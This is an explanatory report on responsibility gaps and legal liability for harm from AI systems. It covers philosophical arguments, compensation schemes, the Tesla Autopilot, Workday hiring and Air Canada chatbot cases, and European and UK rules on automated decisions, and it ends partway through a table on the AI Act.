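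The second company still decided to sell the vehicle knowing that its tests would miss some faults. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that this is the decision to judge. In their view there are no responsibility gaps. Designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the harm if they allowed more risk than is morally acceptable, and otherwise nobody is to blame.

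Matthias dismisses statistics about risk because a low error rate doesn't guarantee anything about a particular case. But people can deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, like the maker of Hilbert's dice. And if replacing human drivers with software cut deaths in a city from 100 a year to 20, the software's maker might have been right to release it. The families of those 20 people would suffer a terrible loss, perhaps with nobody to blame, as already happens after some accidents.

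This reply works well against the claim that unpredictability is itself an excuse, but it leaves two difficulties. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, often on behalf of pedestrians who never agreed to it, and Königs deliberately sets aside the problem of many hands.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) rejects the gap for a different reason. It describes moral responsibility as a dynamic, flexible process that can adapt to new technology. For example, people demand that a company explain and correct a machine's behaviour when nobody meant any harm. But the process can also adapt unfairly, as it does when a moral crumple zone forms.

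### Would a gap matter?

Königs doubts that responsibility gaps, even if they exist, would do much damage. He argues that they would not make companies careless, as is commonly feared, because careless people can still be blamed, made to pay or punished. Only those who took care escape blame, and nobody needs to deter them.

His answer concerns what penalties people deserve, whereas deterrence depends on what others can prove. If a company skipped an important test, it is to blame, but a victim who can't see the company's records may never find out. Managers who expect this have less reason to pay for the test. So a lack of proof can have the bad effects people fear from a gap in responsibility, even if every careless person is blameworthy in principle.

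Königs also disputes Sparrow's claim about war. An army can spare civilians, keep harm proportionate and use the least harmful means whether or not someone can answer for each death. If the point is to show respect for the enemy, an army can also do that with monuments or a minute's silence, and the best way is to kill fewer civilians. The last point is strong, but monuments are a less convincing substitute, because a grieving family may still want to know who decided to send the weapon and why.

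Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no sense, just as a calamity that bothers nobody would not be a calamity. This dispute is partly about words, since Königs could replace "gap" with "harm without blame" and keep the rest of his argument.

Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that people should sometimes welcome such gaps. Some choices are painful whatever one does, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed, and a machine could spare a doctor the burden of choosing. But someone must still decide how the machine ranks patients, so the hospital managers who approve the ranking make the same painful choice for every future pair of patients.

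### Four gaps, four remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), think the debate has treated several problems as one. They separate gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Some invented hospital cases show why a single remedy would not fix them all:

| Gap | What is missing | Hospital case | What might help |
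|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | A system misses a cancer although everyone took care | Clearer rules on acceptable risk |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to others | A doctor can't tell a patient why she followed the system's advice | Training, and systems whose reasons she can follow |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to citizens | A public hospital can't say why software moved a patient down the waiting list | Published criteria and a body that can demand answers |
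| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and act on it | The hospital and the vendor each think the other is checking for errors | Naming who checks what before anyone uses the system |

Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability. The active responsibility gap may be the most useful one to close because it comes before the harm. Once the hospital has accepted the duty to check for errors, failing to check is ordinary carelessness, and its fault can be explained without a theory of learning machines. As a remedy, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for meaningful human control, an idea Santoni de Sio had earlier developed with van den Hoven.

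### Perpetual scapegoats

An organisation can also appear to close a culpability gap by requiring somebody to sign. The philosopher David Danks warns against this in the University of Virginia's *Q&A* (2026). He imagines a radiologist who has to approve every AI diagnosis but has no time to question any. There is then always someone to hold accountable, but only because the system has turned people into "perpetual scapegoats".

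She would have little more chance of catching an error than the recruiter with 29 seconds per applicant. In the liability experiment, jurors gave radiologists little or no credit for having agreed with a mistaken AI, so her signature could expose her to most of the blame.

Danks would prefer the companies that build AI systems to bear some of the liability. He suggests product liability law as one route, and says a company that doesn't want liability can negotiate over it in its contracts. A contract can settle whether a hospital or an AI company ultimately pays, but the patient hasn't signed it and should still be able to claim from either.

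He also suggests that AI systems may need some form of legal personhood, so that they could hold insurance or property for victims to claim. This would help only if somebody gave the systems enough money or insurance to cover claims. Otherwise a company could direct victims to a program that owns nothing. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, report that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee once suggested personhood for AI and robots, but that the idea never reached the European Commission's agenda.

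### Paying without blaming

A victim may need money whether or not anyone deserves blame. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and it collides with a child while running around a flat. The child's medical bills are the same even if neither the parents nor the maker was careless.

The law can compensate victims through strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault. If one robot in 10,000 injured somebody and the average claim was $20,000, the maker could cover every claim by adding $2 to the price of each robot. Danaher therefore considers a gap in compensation much easier to close than a gap in deserved punishment. Königs likewise sees nothing unjust in principle about asking people to pay for harm they caused blamelessly.

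Custers and colleagues would go further and presume that every organisation involved is liable unless it proves that it owed no duty of care. They also want the law to recognise partial duties. For example, a supplier that can't repair a fault might still have a duty to report it. Their approach is meant for cases in which several companies avoid liability by blaming one another, no one is liable, or the wrong person is. They warn that it could discourage innovation and that courts would have to work out the details.

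### Hilbert's remedies and their costs

Hilbert believes existing law can handle most AI cases, but he proposes changes for cases where victims cannot prove who did what. He says little about what the changes would cost.

The first is a presumption of defect. If a chatbot sold as a health service gives dangerous advice, the patient can't find out which training decision caused that advice. Under Hilbert's rule, a court would presume that the system was defective if the harm was of a foreseeable kind. The company could defeat the presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. European product law also has its own presumptions.

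This remedy suits the gap in proof because the company has the records. But companies will sometimes pay for harm they could not have prevented, since it is hard to prove that no better design existed. A small developer with poor records might settle a claim it should have won, or withdraw a useful service. The rule also covers only foreseeable kinds of harm, so it does not help victims of the unforeseeable behaviour that worried Matthias.

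Hilbert models liability for harm with several contributors on Superfund, the American toxic-waste law of 1980. One company might supply the data, a second train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth deploy it. As he describes the law, each would be liable for its share unless it showed otherwise. The actual law can be harsher, because a polluter may have to pay for the whole clean-up unless it shows a reasonable basis for dividing the cost. Two railway companies did so in the 2009 Supreme Court case he cites. The trial judge had set their share at 9%, based on how much of the land they owned, how long they had leased it out and which chemicals had leaked there.

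AI has no obvious measure, like acres or years, for dividing responsibility among companies. A data supplier could count its documents, but a few hundred harmful ones might matter more than millions of others. The companies could spend years arguing over shares while the victim waits. If each company owes only its own share, the victim also bears the risk that one of them goes bankrupt. If the damage is $1 million and a company with a 20% share has no money, the victim gets $800,000. Making every company liable for the full amount would protect the victim, but the solvent companies would have to pay for a failure that wasn't theirs.

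Hilbert's other models are pooled funds. In the United States, a tax on each vaccine dose pays for a compensation programme, which presumes in certain cases that the vaccine caused an injury. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators must pay into a common insurance pool. An AI fund could raise money on a similar scale. A charge of $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would pay for 3,600 awards of $250,000, before administrative costs.

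Such a fund would also pay some people whom AI had not harmed. That may be acceptable for the sake of speed, but such payments would be harder to control than with vaccines, because depression or a bad financial decision can have many causes besides a chatbot. A flat charge would cost a careful company as much as a careless one, so the fund would need to charge more for riskier products. A settlement without findings gives the victim money but no explanation. Hilbert wants such funds to add to claims based on fault, not replace them. The vaccine programme is an awkward precedent for this, since it restricts lawsuits against manufacturers.

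### When insurers exclude AI

Strict liability and presumptions help victims only if the liable company can pay, and small companies usually depend on insurance for that. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made available optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from a general business liability policy. Their effect depends on how many insurers adopt them.

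A business is still liable for a claim that its insurance policy excludes. If a small clinic with $200,000 in assets owes a patient $1 million and its policy excludes the claim, the patient may win in court but never collect most of the money. A large AI developer could pay from its own funds. Exclusions therefore make it more important for victims to be able to claim against developers as well as the local businesses that use their products.

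The wording could also lead to disputes about causation. Suppose the clinic uses one program to detect tumours and a language model to write the report. If the patient gets the wrong treatment, the insurer has a reason to blame the language model, and the clinic has a reason to blame the detector. Without a record of what each program produced, neither side could easily prove its claim.

Clinics could buy separate insurance for AI, much as Danks imagines for self-driving cars, but insurers with few past claims to study may charge a lot or refuse. A government could make this insurance compulsory. If insurers still refused, the government would have to provide it or accept that some businesses must stop using AI. American nuclear law combines private insurance with contributions from every reactor operator and limits the industry's total liability. If damages exceeded that limit, victims would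 have to ask Congress for the rest.

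## How have courts divided liability between people, companies and automated tools?

People harmed by an AI system mostly have to rely on ordinary lawsuits rather than compensation funds. Three North American cases show how existing law has been applied. A jury in Florida divided the fault for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla. Job applicants in California are suing the company whose software screened them. A tribunal in Canada made an airline pay for what its chatbot had told a passenger.

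### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road. McGee dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

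McGee settled with the victims' side, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025), this was the first time Tesla had been held partially liable for misuse of Autopilot. In the Tempe case, by contrast, only the safety driver faced a charge.

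The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that the two sides mostly agreed on before the trial. Many of them counted against McGee. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He had overridden Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road by pressing the accelerator. He knew that he, not the car, was responsible for reacting to stop signs. Autopilot had also switched off 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on this trip, because he kept ignoring its warnings (a "strikeout").

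The strikeouts also counted against Tesla. A driver could clear one by putting the car in park and then back into drive, which McGee often did. Tesla's systems recorded his misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict him. According to the manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane country road. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a message on the screen, which McGee was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor.

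### The alleged defects

The plaintiffs argued that three features of the design were defective:

- Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for. Tesla could have used the car's location to prevent this, a method called geofencing.
- The car judged whether the driver was paying attention by checking for hands on the wheel. A camera pointed at the driver would have been a better check, and one expert thought that a longer lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.
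- The automatic brakes did not react to obstacles outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. The manual was available only electronically, and Tesla had found in its own surveys that a significant number of consumers thought the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself. McGee accepted that he was responsible for the car but had expected it to stop for a parked vehicle.

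Florida has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the failure to use that design makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator. It also argued that no car can be foolproof, and that manufacturers will stop adding safety features if a few reckless drivers can make each one the basis of a lawsuit.

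This answers the complaint about the brakes well, and one of the plaintiffs' experts had stopped short of saying that the brakes should have triggered. It answers the other two complaints less well, because geofencing or a longer lockout would have taken effect minutes earlier. McGee would then have been steering the car himself when the phone fell, and might have left it on the floor.

But McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. People crash while looking for their phones in cars that don't have it, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have done the same. Judge Beth Bloom still let the jury decide. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs had to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, and a crash can have several. Both sides agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the collision in the last five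 seconds. That helps to explain why he got the larger share of liability, but it doesn't eliminate Tesla's share, since Tesla made most of its choices long before those five seconds.

Tesla's supporters also say that the missing features were not standard in 2019. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, describes them as "not widely available". But the Florida statute it cites refers to the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and engineers may know how to build a feature years before most manufacturers sell it. The brief is more persuasive about the drawbacks of some features. Brakes that react to objects beside the road will sometimes activate when nothing is there, and a car behind may then crash into the one that stopped. Uber's engineers were also worried about false alarms when they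 added their one-second delay.

### How $129 million became $243 million

Reuters (2025) reported that the jury set the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla owes 33% of that sum, plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

| | Loss, $ million | Tesla owes, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon Angulo | 70.00 | 23.10 |
| Naibel Benavides Leon's estate | 59.00 | 19.47 |
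| Both (compensatory damages) | 129.00 | 42.57 |
| Punitive damages | | 200.00 |
| Total | | 242.57 |

McGee's 67% comes to about $86 million. He had already settled for an undisclosed amount and was not a defendant at this trial, so the verdict doesn't require him to pay it. The victims therefore bear the risk that his settlement covers only a small part of his share, as they would under Hilbert's proposal to make each company liable for its own part of the harm.

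The division of fault had a limited effect on what Tesla owed, because the jury added the punitive damages in full, and these made up 82% of the total. If the jury had put only 10% of the fault on Tesla, the company would still have owed $212.9 million.

Tesla's appeal could reduce the award. The company primarily wants the punitive damages removed altogether. Florida allows them only for conduct close to the recklessness required for manslaughter, and Tesla says a state appeal court rejected them on nearly identical evidence earlier in 2025. If punitive damages stand, Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages the company itself has to pay. That would cut them to $127.7 million and the total to about $170 million. The cap would also tie the punishment to the share of fault, so a company with 10% of the fault would owe less than $52 million in total. Tesla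 also argues that the US Constitution bars punitive damages greater than the compensatory damages, which would lower its total to about $85 million.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to side with Tesla, or at least to apply the cap.

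On appeal, Tesla argues in part that the plaintiffs' lawyers misled the jury by falsely claiming that it had hidden data from the car. It also says the judge had earlier found no bad faith. But Electrek reports that in October 2025 the same judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

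### If the driver had been the one hurt

Benavides and Angulo were standing by the road and did nothing wrong, but most people killed in Autopilot crashes were driving. In most states, a driver with McGee's share of the fault would have collected no damages, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

The reason is a set of rules called comparative fault, which reduce a claim by the injured person's own share of the blame. States differ over what happens when that share is large. For a driver who loses $1 million, the main versions give these results:

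| Rule | Driver 67% at fault | Driver 50% at fault | Driver 10% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $330,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| No claim above 50% | $0 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| No claim at 50% or above | $0 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Contributory negligence: no claim with any fault | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Most states use one of the two middle rules and a handful keep the last one, though some treat claims over defective products differently. Florida had the pure rule in 2019, so if McGee had been injured and a jury had divided the fault in the same way, he could have claimed a third of his own losses. In 2023 the state barred people who are more than 50% at fault from recovering anything in most cases, so an injured driver with McGee's share of the fault would get nothing today.

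Barring someone mostly to blame for an accident from collecting from someone less to blame seems fair, but with automated systems the rule can also protect a company from much of the cost of a bad design. A system that makes drivers inattentive will mostly hurt inattentive drivers, who are the least able to sue. Suppose ten identical crashes each cause $10 million of harm, and the manufacturer is 33% at fault in each. Eight injure only the driver, and two injure only a bystander. The manufacturer's fair share of the harm is $33 million, but under either of the middle rules it pays $6.6 million, all of it to the bystanders, leaving punitive damages aside.

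### The hiring vendor as an "agent"

McGee knew that Autopilot was on, but job applicants seldom know what software did with their applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces the history of the case and defends Mobley's legal theory.

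American laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In the law of agency, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another party, called the principal, and under the principal's control. If Workday is the employers' agent, it can be directly liable for discrimination. If it only sold them a tool, the applicants would normally have to sue the employers.

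In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of disparate impact go ahead. Disparate impact means that a hiring practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. Assuming Mobley's allegations were true, as she had to at this stage, Lin reasoned that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" because it recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". She also reasoned that employers had handed over a job their own staff used to do, and that nothing in the law distinguished between handing it to software and handing it to a person.

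She contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent. The vendor in the screening example would be treated like Workday, not like the spreadsheet company. The vendor could point out that the employer chose the cut-off of 60, but the score of 57 came from the vendor's own idea of a good employee, not from a rule the employer wrote.

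In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age discrimination claim, which allowed other applicants to receive notice of the case and join it. Lin found that the applicants' claims had enough in common for notices to go out, but did not decide whether the claims were true. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Many of these came from the same people, and the figure does not show how many were unfairly rejected. The collective depends on applicants having the right to sue over disparate impact under the federal age law, and Workday still disputes that they have this right.

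In the latest major ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment law even from people who live elsewhere and applied for jobs elsewhere, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designed, trained and ran its screening software from California, so the rejections came from there. Workday argued that it could not be liable under that law if its customers were not liable. Lin disagreed because in California an agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck out allegations about Workday's own hiring, since earlier versions of the complaint had not included them.

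The judge also let a disability claim proceed, in which one plaintiff alleges that Workday's software can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment. Workday had objected only that the claim came too late, so the ruling doesn't show that the software makes such inferences. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone, and *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) describes the case as far from a final decision on the merits.

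### Can an employer control what it cannot inspect?

Workday's customers cannot see the rules its software uses to rank people, and they cannot supervise the software as it works. This gives a vendor an awkward but serious defence. If the employer doesn't control the tool, the vendor is not acting under the employer's control and so looks like an independent contractor instead of an agent.

Chang replies that agency depends on whether the principal has a right of control, not on whether it uses that right. A lawyer, for instance, is the client's agent even though the client may not be able to direct the lawyer's professional judgement. An employer can cancel its contract with Workday, switch features off or change their settings, audit the results and overturn individual rejections. Chang calls this "Functional Control Inversion", because the employer keeps the formal power while the vendor's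 software makes the decisions.

The power to overturn a rejection distinguishes an agent from a toolmaker better than the power to cancel a subscription, which any customer has, including a customer of the spreadsheet company. Of these powers, it is also the one an employer is least likely to use if rejections go out within minutes. A power that nobody has time to use may satisfy the law of agency, but it would not meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight.

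The two parts of the theory are also in tension. The vendor must have real influence over who gets the job to count as more than a toolmaker, but must stay under the employer's control to count as an agent. A vendor may try to avoid agent status by describing its product as a mere tool or itself as fully independent.

The hardest cases involve products that only make recommendations. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters nearly always follow its recommendations. That fits what is known about automation bias, but it makes a vendor's liability depend on people it doesn't employ. If two employers bought the same product, the vendor would be an agent of the one whose recruiters never overrule it and perhaps not of the one whose recruiters often do. Both the vendor and the applicants would need the recruiters' logs to prove their case.

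Chang also cites as support the agreement between Lin's reasoning, California's employment regulations of October 2025 and the plaintiffs' latest complaint. This agreement is weak evidence that the theory is correct, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling and the plaintiffs' lawyers had good reason to repeat the words of the judge who would hear their case. The regulations still matter because they define "agent" to cover work done partly or wholly by an automated system.

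Employers could still be sued even if Workday turns out to be an agent. Fellows expects such suits to continue because employers make the final decision in most hiring, and advises employers to state in their vendor contracts who will pay if a tool proves biased.

### A chatbot's promise

The smallest of the three claims, against Air Canada, has become one of the best known. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he went to the airline's website to book flights for the funeral. A chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page on the site, which correctly stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused.

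In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false or misleading information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

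Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a description often attributed to the airline itself, and called it a "remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one page was right and another part of the site was wrong.

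Reasonable reliance was essential to Moffatt's claim, so the ruling doesn't make companies liable for every false statement by a chatbot. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. In an American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist false accusations against him. The journalist recognised within about 90 minutes that they were untrue, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Chang distinguishes this case from Mobley's by who had the power to decide. The journalist chose the question and judged the answer himself, whereas Workday's customers allegedly left the judging to the software.

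### Where the courts looked for control

All three defendants attributed the harmful act in some way to someone or something else: Tesla to the driver, Workday to its customers and Air Canada to the chatbot. None of these arguments has fully succeeded so far, but each court located control differently.

The Florida jury had to compare control exercised at different times. McGee had the last chance to prevent the crash, while Tesla had decided months or years earlier where Autopilot would work and how it would respond to inattention. Percentages of fault can express this comparison, though the jury did not have to explain why it chose 33%. In Mobley's case, the judge asked which part of the employer's work the software was doing, and so far she has not needed to divide liability. The Canadian tribunal asked only whose website it was, so it did not need to know who had built the chatbot or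 why it gave a wrong answer.

The Canadian approach is the cheapest for the victim. Hiring an expert on language models would cost more than a C$650 claim is worth, whereas Benavides's family spent four years in litigation before the verdict and needed specialist witnesses on the car's design. But the tribunal's approach leaves out the supplier, which may have been more at fault than the airline. Air Canada could recover its money from the supplier only if their contract allowed it. The approach also works only when a company presents the tool to the public as its own, and an applicant may never learn that a vendor's software was involved.

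### What California's AB 316 rules out

Air Canada's argument would now be harder to make in California. Under AB 316, a state law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers companies ranging from the developer of a model to a business that uses it.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable automatically. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim, and the defendant keeps its other defences. It may, for example:

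- show that the AI system did not cause the harm
- argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm
- point to the fault of another person or company
- raise any other defence that the law allows, such as a claim brought too late.

Tesla could therefore still make its main argument, because it blamed a person rather than the software. Workday could still argue that its software causes no disparity, or that a disparity has a lawful justification. The law removes a defence that courts were already unlikely to accept, so its direct effect may be modest. It may matter more in settlement talks, where a company can no longer hint that a jury might blame only the machine.

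The second of the remaining defences could be hard to distinguish from the forbidden one. A developer barred from arguing that the model acted on its own can still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the model did, and the evidence for the two arguments may be almost the same. Judges will have to decide when an argument about foresight restates the forbidden defence. One way would be to ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, rather than the particular output, as with the maker of Hilbert's dice.

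A defendant can also still blame another company, which becomes a problem when several companies' systems act together. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that AB 316 doesn't specify how to divide liability among those companies. Without a record of what passed from one system to the next, a court would have little evidence for deciding each company's share.

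## What duties does European law give to each company and reviewer in the chain?

The lawsuits against Tesla, Workday and Air Canada all came after the harm. European law also gives companies duties to meet before any harm occurs, but these duties come from several laws that take effect at different times.

| Law | What it mainly does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Restricts decisions that software makes alone | Since May 2018 |
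| New Product Liability Directive | Lets people claim for harm from defective products, including software | To products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | Divides oversight between provider and deployer | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products |

### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

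*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, made it much harder for companies to avoid their duties by relying on the word "solely". Without it, a credit agency could more easily say that it only calculates scores, and a bank could say that one of its employees refused the loan. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about her data, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

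The Court reasoned as follows:

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced that result by automated means.
3. The result affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

Producing a credit score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan.

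The Court ruled this way mainly to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could not get one from the bank either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The ruling therefore attributes the legal decision to SCHUFA, which can explain the score.

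That company may have had only part of the control, because a bank can choose the score below which it refuses a loan. The head of hiring in the screening example made the same kind of choice by setting the cutoff at 60, which turned a score of 57 into a rejection. The Court left open whether the bank was also making an automated decision, so both companies could have duties for the same refusal.

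Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. If a lender regularly approved people with low scores, the same score might count only as advice. A credit agency's duties therefore depend on its customers' habits, which it may not be able to observe. Chang's theory of hiring vendors as agents has the same weakness.

The GDPR mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, so the reasoning in the SCHUFA case could extend to hiring. But SCHUFA was a "controller" under the GDPR because it decided for itself why and how to use people's data. Many hiring vendors score applicants only on an employer's instructions. In that case the employer is also the controller for the scoring, and there is less need to treat the vendor as the one making the decision.

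The Court returned to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a customer was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used the data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. A useful explanation for the woman who scored 57 might be that two more years in her last job would have raised her score to 61.

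### Uber's blocked drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, mainly for breaking Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud or if the driver's customer ratings were too low, and permanently blocked the account if the low ratings continued. The case covered events from 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

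CNIL, the French regulator, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's decisions counted as automated because no human intervened at all. Uber has appealed. In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) reports Uber's reply that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. That may be true, but the complaint is about earlier years. The fine would not compensate the drivers, who would have to claim their lost income separately.

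The case would have been harder if Uber had paid someone to click "confirm" before each account was blocked.

### The British test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", which covers decisions that a person merely clicks to approve. In its recruitment report, *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK regulator (the ICO) asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

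Most employers told the ICO that their hiring tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they used the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers often paid little attention to candidates with low scores. In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager's training says to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Her rejections of the red candidates are solely automated decisions, even though she clicked on each one.

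The same process can therefore be automated for some applicants and not for others. If the recruiter in the screening example spends two minutes on each of the 200 people who passed, she has 80 of her 480 minutes left for the 800 rejected applicants, or six seconds each. The people who passed may well have had meaningful human involvement, but the woman with 57 almost certainly didn't.

The ICO doesn't count the people who designed or configured the tool, because they acted long before the decision and could not change a particular result. This is a reasonable test of whether anyone considered this applicant, but it would be a bad way to decide who is responsible for her rejection, because it leaves out the head of hiring.

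Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* adds that the draft guidance excludes systems that only apply rules a person has set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. The employer probably could not use this exclusion, because no person wrote a rule that turned the applicant's CV into a score of 57. Only the later step of comparing 57 with 60 looks like a rule of this kind.

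British employers can either give every candidate meaningful human involvement or treat the decisions as automated. If they choose the second option, they must tell candidates about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The second option may help applicants more. Spending ten minutes on each of the 800 rejected files would take 133 hours, but if 40 of the rejected applicants asked for a review, ten minutes each would take less than seven hours. However, this helps only people who know they can ask and are willing to do so.

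The details may still change because the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft, released for consultation in March, and a statutory code of practice is to follow. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### What the AI Act asks of vendor and employer

Article 22 mainly concerns whether software may decide alone. The AI Act also regulates how people supervise software they use to help them decide. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The screening tool would be high-risk, with the vendor as provider and the employer as deployer.

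| | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
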